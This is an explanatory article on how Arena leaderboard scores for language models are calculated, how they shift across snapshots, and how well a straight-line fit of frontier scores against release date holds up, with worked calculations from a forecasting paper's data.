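# Arena scores of frontier language models: fitting a line to release date and training compute, and how well it predicts new releases

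## What an arena score is and what the linear fit claims

Arena is a public website that rates large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. It shows people two answers to the same request and asks which one they prefer. It uses the votes to calculate each model's arena score and ranks the models on a leaderboard. Developers cite the leaderboard when they release new models, and forecasters use it to measure how fast models improve. In February 2025, four researchers reported that the scores of the best models rise in nearly a straight line, both over time and with the logarithm of the computation used in training. Extending such a line gives predicted scores for models that nobody has built yet.

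The site now called Arena opened in April 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a project of LMSYS, a research collective that grew out of the University of California, Berkeley. The launch post, LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), ranked nine open models on 4,700 votes from a single week. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the paper that sets out the method, reports that about 90,000 people had cast some 240,000 votes by January 2024. The project moved to its own website in September 2024 as LMArena, and announced in April 2025 that it was becoming a company. In January 2026 it shortened its name to Arena and reported an audience of more than 5 million people a month.

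### Casting a vote

A visitor types in any request. The site sends it to two models and shows their answers side by side without names, as Arena's *How It Works* describes. The visitor can continue the conversation before voting. By the end of April 2023 the site offered four buttons: A is better, B is better, tie, and both are bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. Arena also lets people compare models whose names they can see, but according to its *FAQ* those votes do not count towards the ranking.

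The site picks the two models. LMArena (2025) wrote that it shows the best models and the newest ones more often, partly because visitors want them and partly so that new models collect enough votes quickly.

Visitors write their own requests, so there is no answer key, and a vote records a preference. To check how well these preferences reflect quality, Chiang and colleagues had Berkeley graduate students act as experts and judge a sample of the same comparisons, blind and with access to a search engine. Arena voters agreed with individual experts 73% to 83% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 79% to 90% of the time. Chiang and colleagues attributed most of the difference to voters overlooking factual errors. They also expected the voters to be mainly hobbyists and researchers rather than a cross-section of the public.

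### Turning votes into scores

Arena expresses its scores on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. If R_A and R_B are the scores of models A and B, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Only the gap between the two scores enters the formula. A gap of 400 points makes the exponent −1, so the probability is 1/(1 + 0.1), or ten chances in eleven. Four gaps worked through:

| Lead of A over B | Odds in A's favour | Probability that A wins |
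|---|---|---|
| 25 points | 1.15 to 1 | 53.6% |
| 80 points | 1.58 to 1 | 61.3% |
| 160 points | 2.51 to 1 | 71.5% |
| 400 points | 10 to 1 | 90.9% |

Each additional point of lead multiplies the odds that a user prefers the higher-scored model by a constant factor. An 80-point lead gives odds of about 1.58 to 1, so a 160-point lead gives 1.58 times 1.58, or about 2.5 to 1. A lead of 25 points, which can separate first place from fifth on a leaderboard, is hard for any single user to notice.

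Chatbot Arena at first computed its scores the way chess federations do, with a running update. Every model started at 1000. After each vote the program compared the result with the formula's prediction and moved both scores a little:

new R_A = old R_A + K × (actual result − predicted result)

The result is 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and one half for a tie, and K sets the size of the step. A copy of the leaderboard code on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and software, uses K = 4. If a model that trails by 160 points wins, it gains 4 × (1 − 0.285), or about 2.9 points. If the favourite wins, the favourite gains only 1.1 points.

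This suits chess players, who get better and worse and whose recent games should count for more, but it suits language models badly. The scores depend on the order in which votes arrive, and LMSYS found that they moved around considerably. As a temporary fix, it reran the calculation on 1,000 reshuffled copies of the vote history, which steadied the scores but produced margins of error that were too wide. In December 2023 it replaced the running update with the Bradley–Terry model. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* update of that month gives two reasons for the change. The site holds the full record of votes, so it doesn't need to update scores after each one, and most language models stay fixed once released, so an old vote is as informative as a new one.

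The Bradley–Terry model gives each competitor one fixed score for its strength and derives every win probability from differences in score. It uses the same curve as the Elo formula but estimates the scores differently. For any trial set of scores, the formula assigns a probability to each vote, and the computer searches for the set that makes all the recorded votes together most probable (the maximum likelihood estimate). With only two models and no ties, the lead can be calculated directly from the share of votes. If model A wins 715 votes out of 1,000, the best estimate of its lead is 160 points. With hundreds of models, the program has to fit all pairings at once, using a single score for each model.

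An arena score is an average over whatever people happen to ask, so it can hide large differences between topics. Chiang and colleagues took the June 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 2, and had a newer OpenAI model, GPT-4 Turbo, judge their answers to 30 requests from each of several topics. GPT-4 won 97% of the comparisons on programming simple games in Python and 53% of those on film recommendations. By the formula, that is a lead of nearly 600 points on the first topic and about 23 on the second, though both figures come from tiny samples.

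Arena scores also assume that a model's strength is fixed, but companies sometimes update a model without changing its name. LMSYS had been pooling the votes for two versions of GPT-4. When it separated them, the March 2023 version scored 1201 and the June version 1152, a gap that would give the older one 57% of the votes. LMSYS could not tell whether people really preferred the older version or whether the voters and their requests had changed in between, so it put the March version back online to collect direct comparisons.

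Ties need a rule too, because the Bradley–Terry model doesn't allow for them. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) found that 18.7% of 1.8 million votes up to August 2024 were ties and 17.0% were "both are bad". The leaderboard code on Hugging Face counts both kinds as half a win for each side. The "probability" in the formula is therefore an expected share of wins, including these half wins, and the rule brings scores closer together. Suppose the better of two models wins two thirds of the votes that choose a side. Its lead would be 120 points if every vote chose a side, but 75 points if 64% did, which is about the proportion Chen and colleagues found.

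### Margins of error

A model's score comes from a limited number of votes, and a different set of voters would have given it a slightly different score. Arena reports this uncertainty as a 95% confidence interval. After December 2023, LMSYS computed the interval with the bootstrap. This method draws votes at random from the real record, allowing repeats, until it has a new record of the same size, then estimates all the scores again. After many rounds, the range that holds the middle 95% of a model's scores is its interval. Chiang and colleagues preferred a formula, the "sandwich" standard error, which gave narrower intervals in large samples and stays valid in such samples even if the real win rates do not follow the Bradley–Terry curve exactly. The current code, introduced with LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, also uses a formula instead of the bootstrap.

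More votes mean narrower intervals. On the leaderboard for hard prompts that LMArena published in October 2025, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 1461, plus or minus 11, after about 3,000 votes, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1462, plus or minus 6, after about 23,000. Nobody could tell from those figures which model was ahead, and for this reason Arena now publishes a range of possible ranks beside each score. The intervals cover only random variation in the votes, not changes in who votes or what they ask.

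### Why the zero point is a convention

Adding 100 points to every score on the leaderboard would not change the gaps between models or the predicted win rates. Votes therefore can't determine the overall level of the scores, so someone has to choose it. Chiang and colleagues set the first model's strength to zero in their equations. The code on Hugging Face multiplies the strengths by 400, adds 1000, and then shifts the whole list so that llama-13b, an early Meta model, scores exactly 800. Arena describes the multiplying and adding as purely cosmetic.

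The choice can change the published scores by hundreds of points. In LMArena's sample output for Arena-Rank, which uses votes it released in July 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 1124 and a March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o scores 1078. On the October leaderboard for hard prompts, they scored 1462 and 1448, which is 338 and 370 points higher. Most of each increase is a common shift that has no meaning, and the 32-point difference between the increases comes from different votes and settings.

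The choice of zero point doesn't affect the slope of a line fitted to the scores, because adding the same amount to every score only shifts the line up or down. But when scores come from different snapshots (leaderboards published on different dates), a change of zero point between them can be mistaken for progress.

It also follows that an arena score doesn't measure how good a model is in absolute terms. Chen and colleagues analyzed 1.26 million votes between models whose versions never changed. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, so voters were getting harder to please. When voters picked a side, they picked the stronger model about as often in August 2024 as in January 2024 (its share had fallen earlier, in the months after May 2023, when votes were few). Arena's scores rest on these relative judgments, which were steadier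 than the absolute ones. But because of the rule for ties, changes in voters' standards can still affect scores slightly. In the example above, if the proportion of votes that choose a side fell from 64% to 50%, the better model's lead would shrink from 75 points to 58 even though neither model had changed.

### The two claims

A frontier model, in what follows, is one that scored higher than every model released before it, within the set under study. The first claim is that the scores of frontier models rise by a constant number of points per year:

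score = a + b × release date in years

The second is that they rise by a constant number of points for every tenfold increase in training compute:

score = c + d × log10(training compute)

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. The totals differ so much between models that researchers plot them on a logarithmic scale, where every tenfold increase, such as from 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP, covers the same distance. The values of a and b, or c and d, are those of the least-squares line, which minimizes the sum of the squared vertical distances to the points. R squared, the usual measure of fit, is the share of the variation in scores that the line accounts for. It is 1 if every point lies on the line and 0 if the line does no better than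 the average score.

If arena scores rise by a constant number of points per year, the best model of any year has the same odds of beating the best model of the year before. With a slope of 160 points per year, for example, it would win 71.5% of its comparisons with the best model from one year earlier and 90.9% with the best from two and a half years earlier. A constant slope does not show whether the models' usefulness grows at a steady pace.

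If developers multiply their training compute by the same factor every year, the logarithm of compute rises linearly with time, and each of the two claims implies the other. The two lines give different forecasts when spending on compute speeds up or slows down, or when developers find ways to get better models from the same compute. A forecaster then has to decide which line to trust.

Pimpale, Højmark, Scheurer and Hobbhahn made both claims in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025), a paper from Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. They used arena scores to predict how well AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) would do on tests of programming, computer security and AI research. Their preferred method fitted a straight line from release date to arena score, then an S-shaped curve from arena score to the test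 result.

Fitting arena scores to release date has two practical advantages. Release dates are public, whereas developers often keep training compute secret. Arena scores also have no fixed maximum. A percentage test score cannot exceed 100, so a straight line fitted to such scores must eventually fail.

Arena scores have no upper limit, but large gaps between them are hard to measure directly. The formula gives the better model 99% of the votes at a gap of 800 points and 99.9% at 1,200, so direct comparisons between very old and very new models give almost no information about the size of the gap. The measured gap between a model from 2023 and one from 2026 therefore depends on a chain of closer contests between models released in between.

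## Choosing scores that can be compared across years

The June 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4 had an arena score of 1152 in December 2023, 1181 in June 2025 and 1276 in November 2026. OpenAI offered that version as a fixed model, so the extra 124 points come from changes in how the site gathers votes and turns them into scores, not from improvements to GPT-4. The best model of November 2026 scored 1526, which is 250 points above GPT-4's score from the same month and 374 above its score from December 2023.

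Arena has released every leaderboard it has published. The announcement describes a chart in which the average score of the top five text models rises from a little over 1,000 in May 2023 to nearly 1,500. The chart joins scores that Arena calculated under different rules, so part of the rise may come from changes in the rules rather than in the models.

Two procedures avoid the problem. The simpler one is to take every score from a single snapshot. Those scores are comparable because Arena estimates them together and by the same rules. The other is to link two snapshots through the models they share. The median difference between the shared models' later and earlier scores is the offset, and subtracting it from all the later scores puts them roughly on the earlier scale. This works well only if the shared models' scores all changed by about the same amount, which depends on what Arena changed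 between the two dates.

### Changes in which votes count

Arena applies new rules to old votes, so a rule change can change old models' scores. OpenAI's o1, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B each had 4% to 6% fewer votes in Arena's November 2026 list than in its June 2025 list.

Most of the changes since mid-2025 appear in LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2025). On 14 July 2025 the site strengthened its filter for repeated requests. The filter limits how many votes are kept for each of the most frequent 0.5% of requests, which removes about 10% of all votes. The update also improved detection of conversations in which a visitor tries to identify the model, for instance by asking its name. These made up less than 4% of votes, and they matter because the comparison is supposed to be blind.

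On 23 July 2025 the site began giving less weight to votes from common pairings, because some pairs of models meet far more often than others and new models start with few votes. This can shift a model's score, since a model can do better against some opponents than its single score predicts, and the weights determine how much each opponent counts. If win rates followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly, the change would make the scores noisier without moving them in any particular direction. The site warned that the new weights would widen the margins of error and produce more ties in the ranking.

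A filter added on 17 September 2025 removes votes from people whose voting patterns are statistically anomalous, on the grounds that they vote arbitrarily. Arbitrary votes bring scores closer together. Suppose that, without them, one model would win 71.5% of its comparisons with another, a lead of 160 points. If a tenth of the voters chose at random, its win rate would drop to about 69.4% and its lead to 142 points. Removing those voters would raise the lead by 18 points, although neither model had changed.

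Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that on 13 January 2026 Arena finished a new data pipeline that applies the existing filters more consistently. Arena reported very small changes in the rankings but warned that models with few votes might move more.

On 12 May 2026, Arena began counting a new kind of vote. Since March, it had been turning one in ten of its direct chats, in which a visitor talks to a single model, into a comparison between two models drawn at random. Over the month after that change, it also added the votes it had collected since March. The requests in these sessions are longer and harder, and more of them concern programming. Arena found that voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation. It estimates both biases together with the scores and removes them.

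Of the direct-chat votes, Arena uses only those that pick a winner. The rule for ties pulls scores closer together, so adding votes without ties should widen the gaps between models somewhat across the whole scale.

The website has also changed. A new interface officially launched on 27 May 2025 (Arena, 2025). LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* reports that about 70% of votes from around that time were the first in their session, and that one session had 118 votes. For later votes in a session, the models' input includes the earlier conversation, so they are not answering a fresh request.

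### Style control

People may prefer an answer because it is long and neatly laid out rather than because it is right. LMSYS (2024) introduced an adjustment for this, called style control, on 28 August 2024. The method, as set out by Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, adds a few terms to the Bradley–Terry model:

log-odds that A beats B = (strength of A − strength of B) + c₁z₁ + c₂z₂ + c₃z₃ + c₄z₄

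The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, and each unit is worth about 174 points on the Elo scale. The four z terms measure how the two answers differ in length, number of headings, number of bold passages and number of lists. Each c is a coefficient that shows how strongly voters respond to that feature. For length, the difference is

z = (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

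Dividing by the sum makes the difference relative. A gap of 20 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) gives 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40 tokens. A further step rescales the features so that their coefficients can be compared.

The program estimates the strengths and the coefficients together. It can separate their effects because a model writes longer answers to some requests than to others. If model A beats model B more often when A's answer is the longer one, the program attributes the extra wins to length.

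This example uses invented numbers and leaves out the rescaling. Model A wins 60% of its comparisons with model B, which gives it a lead of 70 points. A's answers are 600 tokens long and B's are 200, so z is 0.5. If the coefficient for length is 0.3, length adds 0.15 to the log-odds, or 26 points. Style control subtracts those 26 points, which reduces A's lead to 44.

When Li and colleagues applied the method in 2024, the small models GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. Length had by far the largest effect of the four features.

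The adjustment can also remove too much. A model that explains its reasoning step by step will write more and may also be right more often. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their data are observational, so a regression may attribute to length an effect that comes from better content. They hoped to settle the question with randomized trials.

Style control removes most of the effect of answer length and formatting from the scores, so it affects the trend over time if newer models write longer or more heavily formatted answers than older ones. A forecaster may reasonably use either style-controlled or unadjusted scores, but each line should be fitted to only one kind.

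Style control was optional at first but had become the usual setting by 26 August 2025. On that date, LMArena announced that its search leaderboard would return to the ordinary Bradley–Terry model while it studied how style affects search answers. Scores copied from the main page in 2024 are therefore not adjusted for style, but those copied in 2026 are.

### Linking 2024 scores to 2025 and 2026

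The paper by Pimpale and colleagues lists arena scores from late 2024. Five of its models also appear in two later snapshots. The first, from 25 June 2025, has no style control and comes from Cherry Studio's *Model Leaderboard* (2025), an automated copy of Arena's scores. The second is the style-controlled leaderboard that Arena showed in mid-November 2026. The changes in this table are calculated from the published scores, relative to those in the paper.

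| Model | Paper, late 2024 | June 2025 | Change | November 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | 1285 | 1283 | −2 | 1336 | +51 |
| o1 | 1335 | 1367 | +32 | 1402 | +67 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024 version) | 1284 | 1301 | +17 | 1374 | +90 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1247 | 1265 | +18 | 1293 | +46 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 1259 | 1275 | +16 | 1303 | +44 |
| Median (the offset) | | | +17 | | +51 |

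The offset to June 2025 is +17, almost certainly because the scale's zero point changed. A copy of the leaderboard from early April 2025 on Hugging Face lists GPT-4.5 at 1398 and a preview version of xAI's Grok 3 at 1404. By late June they had risen 17 and 18 points, to 1415 and 1422. The early Meta model llama-13b, which the site's older code fixed at 800, was at 817. One of the weakest models on the list and two of the strongest had therefore risen by nearly the same amount, which indicates that the whole scale shifted and the gaps between models stayed about the same.

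GPT-4o and o1 do not fit this pattern, probably because the paper lists scores from earlier versions under their names. In June 2025, the May 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 1302 and o1-preview scored 1352, each 17 points above the paper's figure for the corresponding model. If the paper's two scores belong to those versions, all five models moved by 16 to 18 points. This close agreement also indicates that the paper used scores without style control.

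The offset to November 2026 is +51, ranging from +44 to +90. Swapping the two versions changes the median to +54 but leaves the range the same. Arena puts the margin of error for each of these five scores at 3 or 4 points, so random variation in the votes can't explain the 46-point spread.

Style control probably explains much of it. Cherry Studio's copy also gives each model's rank with style control in June 2025. The adjustment lifted Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 46th to 25th, GPT-4o from 58th to 42nd and o1 from 14th to 12th. It lowered Llama 3.1 70B from 75th to 82nd and Qwen2.5 72B from 69th to 74th. Between that snapshot and November 2026, the models that the adjustment had lifted most also gained the most points: 73 for Claude, 53 for GPT-4o, 35 for o1, and 28 each for Llama and Qwen.

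The best single offset for converting the paper's scores to the November 2026 leaderboard is therefore +51, but it can be wrong by about 40 points for an individual model. GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 came out too late for the paper, but we can use them to check the offset because the April 2025 leaderboard still used the old zero point. From April 2025 to November 2026, GPT-4.5 gained 47 points and Grok 3 only 7. Adding them to the five models gives a median of +47, so the typical shift is fairly secure. But a model released in 2026 has no score on the old scale, so we can't measure its own offset, which adds uncertainty to any test of the paper's forecasts. An offset calculated from scores without style control, which Arena also publishes, should vary less from model to model.

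There is a further problem that no offset can fix. These are the two later snapshots again, this time for models that led the field or came close to it when they were released:

| Model | Released | June 2025, unadjusted | November 2026, style-controlled | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | March 2023 | 1204 | 1288 | +84 |
| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | 1265 | 1322 | +57 |
| GPT-4o (first version) | May 2024 | 1302 | 1346 | +44 |
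| o1-preview | September 2024 | 1352 | 1389 | +37 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 1415 | 1445 | +30 |
| Grok 3 (preview) | February 2025 | 1422 | 1411 | −11 |

Older models gained more. GPT-4.5 leads the first GPT-4 by 211 points in the June 2025 snapshot, but by 157 in the November 2026 snapshot. Grok 3's lead over the first GPT-4 shrinks from 218 points to 123. A line fitted to frontier models' scores is therefore flatter on the newer scale, even with the same models and release dates. Style control may be part of the reason, but the filters, the weights and the direct-chat votes also changed between the snapshots, and their effects can't be separated using the two tables.

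For this reason, a slope in points per year means little without the snapshot date and the type of score. Subtracting 51 points from a 2026 score corrects the scale's level but not its compression.

Taking all scores from one snapshot avoids the offset but leaves out some models. The list that Arena (2026) published on 18 November 2026 has 422 models, but no Claude model older than Claude 3. Arena's downloadable dataset can lag behind its website, so the date also needs checking when the scores come from the dataset. In *Text style control is out of sync*, a discussion on the dataset's page, andreferretti pointed out that Gemini 3.5 Flash was in the top ten on the website but missing from the data. A maintainer then updated the file by hand.

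### Do old models lose points as better ones arrive?

Whether old models lose arena points when stronger ones join depends on how the site fixes the zero point of the scale. People who object to trends in arena scores often assume that old models must lose points because the scale is relative.

The objection was correct for the running update that Chatbot Arena used until December 2023. Each vote moved points from one model to the other, so voting never changed the total. A new model started with 1000 points, and if it rose to 1300, the extra 300 points came from the models it beat.

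If a Bradley–Terry model centres scores on the average of the field, adding a stronger model lowers the scores of the older ones. For example, suppose three models score 1000, 1100 and 1200, with an average of 1100, and a fourth is added that is 100 points better than the best of them. To keep the average at 1100, the program has to lower every score by 50 points, so the old models drop to 950, 1050 and 1150 and the new one gets 1250. The top score rises by only 50 points, from 1200 to 1250, although the new model is 100 points better than the previous best. A trend line through the top scores of these two snapshots would understate progress by half.

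Adding a new model does not change the old scores if one model's score is fixed as an anchor. If the program always gives the anchor 1000 points, the three old models keep their scores and the new one gets 1300. Old scores then change only when new votes or new rules change the estimated gap between a model and the anchor.

The older leaderboard code anchored the text scores to llama-13b at 800 points, and the scores from 2026 also behave as if they were anchored. Seven models from the top of the list in LMArena's *Text Arena* (2026), dated 16 January, can be compared with the mid-November leaderboard:

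| Model | January 2026 | November 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1490 | 1486 | −4 |
| Grok 4.1 (thinking) | 1477 | 1465 | −12 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1472 | 1473 | +1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (thinking) | 1470 | 1474 | +4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1467 | 1470 | +3 |
| Grok 4.1 | 1465 | 1459 | −6 |
| GPT-5.1 (high) | 1458 | 1455 | −3 |

The median change is −3 points. Over the same ten months, the top score rose from 1490 to 1526 and the number of models grew from 298 to 422. If scores were centred on the field average and the 124 additional models were on average 100 points better than the older ones, every older model's score would have fallen by about 29 points, far more than the median change. The offset between these two snapshots is small because both use style control and come after the changes of 2025.

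A model's rank depends on how many better models have joined the leaderboard, so ranks are no use for measuring a trend. For example, o1 was 14th in June 2025, 164th on 18 November 2026 and 168th four days later, when Arena (2026) listed 427 models. Over those four days, the scores of the 13 models in both top-15 lists changed by at most one point.

Misunderstanding the scale can also lead people to suspect companies of making their models worse. *Arena AI Model ELO History*, a public website, charts each company's best score over time to expose hidden changes to models after release, and its guide describes any decline between releases as degradation. Companies do sometimes change models without saying so, but Grok 3's loss of 11 points between June 2025 and November 2026 could just as well come from style control or the filters. A better test is whether a model fell relative to others in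 the same two snapshots while the scoring method stayed the same.

### Whether voters' standards affect the scale

Linking snapshots also assumes that voters judge the same pair of models in much the same way from year to year. The study by Chen and colleagues is the best evidence on this. The models in it did not change, so any trend must come from the voters, their requests or the website.

Voters became harder to please, and the share of "both are bad" votes on the same pair of models kept rising. In 2024 it rose by 1.91 percentage points a month, slightly faster than over the whole period. Fourteen pairs had at least 50 votes in both mid-2023 and 2024, and the share rose for all of them, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

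Harder requests do not seem to be the main cause. When Chen and colleagues adjusted for the language, subject and difficulty of the requests, the trend over the whole period fell only from 1.71 to 1.63 points a month. They also followed about 24,500 voters, identified by network address, for at least a month each, and found that these voters became harsher by 1.90 points a month. People who joined later were harsher from their first recorded vote.

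Arena scores, however, depend on which answer people prefer. When voters picked a winner in 2024, they chose the stronger model 66.5% of the time, and this share showed no trend (0.00 percentage points a month). The 95% confidence interval for the total change over those seven and a half months runs from −1.9 to +1.9 percentage points. A share of 66.5% corresponds to a lead of 119 Arena points, so the data are compatible with that lead having shrunk to about 104 points or grown to about 134. That rules out a large distortion of the scale, but not a modest one. The share also pools many pairs of models, so changes in opposite directions could cancel out.

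Voters' preferences were less steady in 2023. The stronger model's share fell by as much as 9.4 points in the first months, when there were few votes on a small set of early models. From December 2023 onward, it stayed 4 to 6 points below its May 2023 level. Gaps between early models may therefore look larger or smaller depending on when people voted on them, and these models are the earliest points on any trend line.

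The study supports using shared models to link snapshots, because voters' judgments of these models' relative strength held steady through 2024 even as their opinions of absolute quality changed. Chen and colleagues also showed that shared models can be used to correct the absolute judgments. For each of 18 unchanged models, they estimated the monthly drift in "both are bad" votes from pairs that did not include that model. Subtracting this drift cut the average trend from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

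The votes in the study end on 14 August 2024, two weeks before LMSYS introduced style control. They all predate the new interface, the 2025 filters and the direct-chat votes, so the study cannot show whether preferences between unchanged models stayed as stable in 2025 and 2026.

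## Fitting the line to release dates

Apollo Research reported that a straight line fitted to frontier models' release dates and arena scores had an R squared of at least 0.91, but it gave neither the slope nor the intercept. Its appendix lists the data in two tables, which produce very different slopes. The table of models with open weights, which anyone can download, gives a slope of about 160 points a year. The other table, mostly proprietary models available only through their developers' own services, gives about 77. These slopes and all those below are calculated from the two tables.

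### Choosing the frontier models

To find the frontier models, sort the models by release date and go down the list, keeping each one that sets a new record.

The open-weight table has 51 models, and the paper used the 38 with complete entries. Nine of these set a record, meaning they scored higher than every earlier model in the group. The earliest is LMSYS's chatbot Vicuna-7B, with a score of 1005. Databricks's Dolly comes next with 822, and Meta's Llama-2-70B later sets a record of 1093. The next three records are small improvements, and then in April 2024 Llama-3-70B beats the previous record by 81 points. The last models in the group are two small Llama 3.2 models from September 2024, which score far below the record.

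The paper's rule excludes a model only if an earlier one scored higher. Read literally, it includes all three sizes of Llama 2, which Meta released together, because the two smaller ones beat Vicuna and the largest did not come out before them. Llama-3-8B qualifies for the same reason, which makes twelve frontier models instead of nine. The calculation below keeps only the best model of each day, which fits the usual idea of a frontier better.

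### Calculating the line

The least-squares slope is

slope = sum of (date − mean date) × (score − mean score) / sum of (date − mean date)²

The paper gives dates as decimal years, so 2024.50 is the middle of 2024. The nine models have a mean date of 2024.043, or mid-January 2024, and a mean score of 1152.3. The last column shows the residual, which is the model's actual score minus its score on the fitted line.

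| Model | Date | Score | Date − mean | Score − mean | Product | (Date − mean)² | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 2023.22 | 1005 | −0.823 | −147.3 | 121.3 | 0.678 | −16 |
| Llama-2-70B | 2023.55 | 1093 | −0.493 | −59.3 | 29.3 | 0.243 | +19 |
| WizardLM-70B | 2023.61 | 1106 | −0.433 | −46.3 | 20.1 | 0.188 | +23 |
| Yi-34B | 2023.84 | 1111 | −0.203 | −41.3 | 8.4 | 0.041 | −9 |
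| Qwen1.5-32B | 2024.10 | 1125 | 0.057 | −27.3 | −1.5 | 0.003 | −36 |
| Llama-3-70B | 2024.30 | 1206 | 0.257 | 53.7 | 13.8 | 0.066 | +13 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 2024.49 | 1219 | 0.447 | 66.7 | 29.8 | 0.200 | −5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 2024.56 | 1247 | 0.517 | 94.7 | 48.9 | 0.267 | +12 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 2024.72 | 1259 | 0.677 | 106.7 | 72.2 | 0.458 | −1 |

Before rounding, the products add up to 342.15 and the squares to 2.1438. The slope is therefore 342.15 / 2.1438 = 159.6 points a year. The line has to pass through the mean date and the mean score, which fixes its height:

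score = 1145.4 + 159.6 × (year − 2024)

The squared residuals sum to 2,887, and the squared differences between the scores and their mean sum to 57,494. R squared is therefore 1 − 2,887 / 57,494, or 0.95.

Much of the line's fit depends on the frontier rule. A line through all 38 models rises by 123 points a year and has an R squared of only 0.33, because developers kept releasing small, weak models alongside their best ones. Record scores can only go up, so some of the frontier line's better fit comes from the selection itself.

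### How much the choice of models matters

The earliest point on the line has the wrong date. The paper's table dates version 1.5 of Vicuna-7B to March 2023, when LMSYS released the first Vicuna, but LMSYS's *Vicuna Weights* gives 1 August 2023 as the release date of version 1.5. The table also dates Llama 2 to July 2023, four months after the date it gives for version 1.5, even though version 1.5 is a fine-tuned Llama 2 according to LMSYS's *Vicuna Model Card*.

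With the right date, Vicuna no longer sets a record, because the earlier Llama-2-70B scored 88 points more. Dolly becomes the first model in the list, so it counts as the frontier by default. It scored 822, which is 271 points fewer than Llama-2-70B, dated less than three weeks later in the table. The slope rises to 232. Leaving out Dolly as well and starting from Llama 2 gives a slope of 149.

The other choices have smaller effects:

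| Open-weight models used | Frontier models | Slope (points a year) | R squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 38 models, best of each day | 9 | 160 | 0.95 |
| The same, with the paper's rule read literally | 12 | 162 | 0.93 |
| All 51 models in the table | 11 | 154 | 0.89 |
| The 38 models plus Llama 3.1 405B | 8 | 168 | 0.93 |
| Starting from Llama-2-70B | 8 | 149 | 0.93 |
| Vicuna moved to August 2023 | 9 | 232 | 0.67 |

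Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest model of July 2024, appears only in the paper's other table, with a score of 1268. That is higher than any score in the open-weight table, so the 38 models are an incomplete record even of open-weight progress. Three models appear in both tables with scores that differ by only one point, so the two tables can be compared directly.

In every version except the one that starts with Dolly, the open-weight frontier rose by about 150 to 170 points a year between mid-2023 and September 2024. The first model in the list strongly affects the slope because its release date is far from the mean. Vicuna alone contributes 0.678 of the 2.144 in the slope formula's denominator, or almost a third.

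### Where the 159.42 line comes from

*What is LMArena actually measuring*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a specific version of the release-date fit:

score = 159.42 × year − 321514.88

The post's author presents this as the paper's rule and uses it to judge models released in 2025, most of them proprietary, but doesn't explain where the two numbers come from.

The forum line's coefficients look very much like a fit to the open-weight models. Its slope differs from that of the nine-model line by 0.2 points a year. The intercepts, −321,515 and about −321,885, differ more because they are scores extrapolated back to the year zero, where a small difference in slope adds up to hundreds of points. At the start of 2024, the forum line gives 1151 and the nine-model line gives 1145, and the gap stays at about 6 points throughout 2023 and 2024.

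Leaving out Yi-34B and Qwen1.5-32B brings the two lines to within one point of each other over the same period. The remaining difference could easily come from rounding, since a hundredth of a year corresponds to 1.6 points at this slope. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because there are 36 ways to drop two models out of nine, so a close match could be luck, and the frontier rule would not exclude those two.

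Apollo Research's chart of its fits supports the same conclusion. It plots arena scores, alongside a combined score from six standard tests, against release date and training compute. The appendix gives the test results, and the model and data sizes needed to estimate compute, only for the open-weight models, so the chart's date line almost certainly runs through those models. The R squared values of 0.95 for nine models and 0.93 for twelve are consistent with the chart's caption, which reports at least 0.91 for every line.

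The height of the line also rules out the most obvious alternative, a fit to the paper's proprietary models. That fit, calculated next, is almost 100 points higher at the start of 2024. The 159.42 line was therefore probably fitted to open-weight models, although neither the paper's text nor the post confirms this.

### The same fit for proprietary models

The paper's second table lists the 17 models that Apollo Research used to forecast the performance of AI agents. Fourteen have arena scores, and ten of those are proprietary models from OpenAI and Anthropic. With the table's own dates, seven models set records, all of them proprietary:

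| Model | Date in the table | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (January 2024 version) | 15 March 2022 | 1106 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024 version) | 6 November 2023 | 1256 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024 version) | 20 June 2024 | 1268 |
| GPT-4o mini | 18 July 2024 | 1274 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | 6 August 2024 | 1285 |
| o1-mini | 12 September 2024 | 1306 |
| o1 | 17 December 2024 | 1335 |

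The same formulas give

score = 1247.1 + 76.7 × (year − 2024)

with an R squared of 0.96. This slope is less than half the open-weight one. At this pace the best model would win only 61% of its comparisons with the best model from a year before, instead of 71.5%. Both lines fit their own data closely, so a high R squared is no help in choosing between them.

### What the release dates do to the slope

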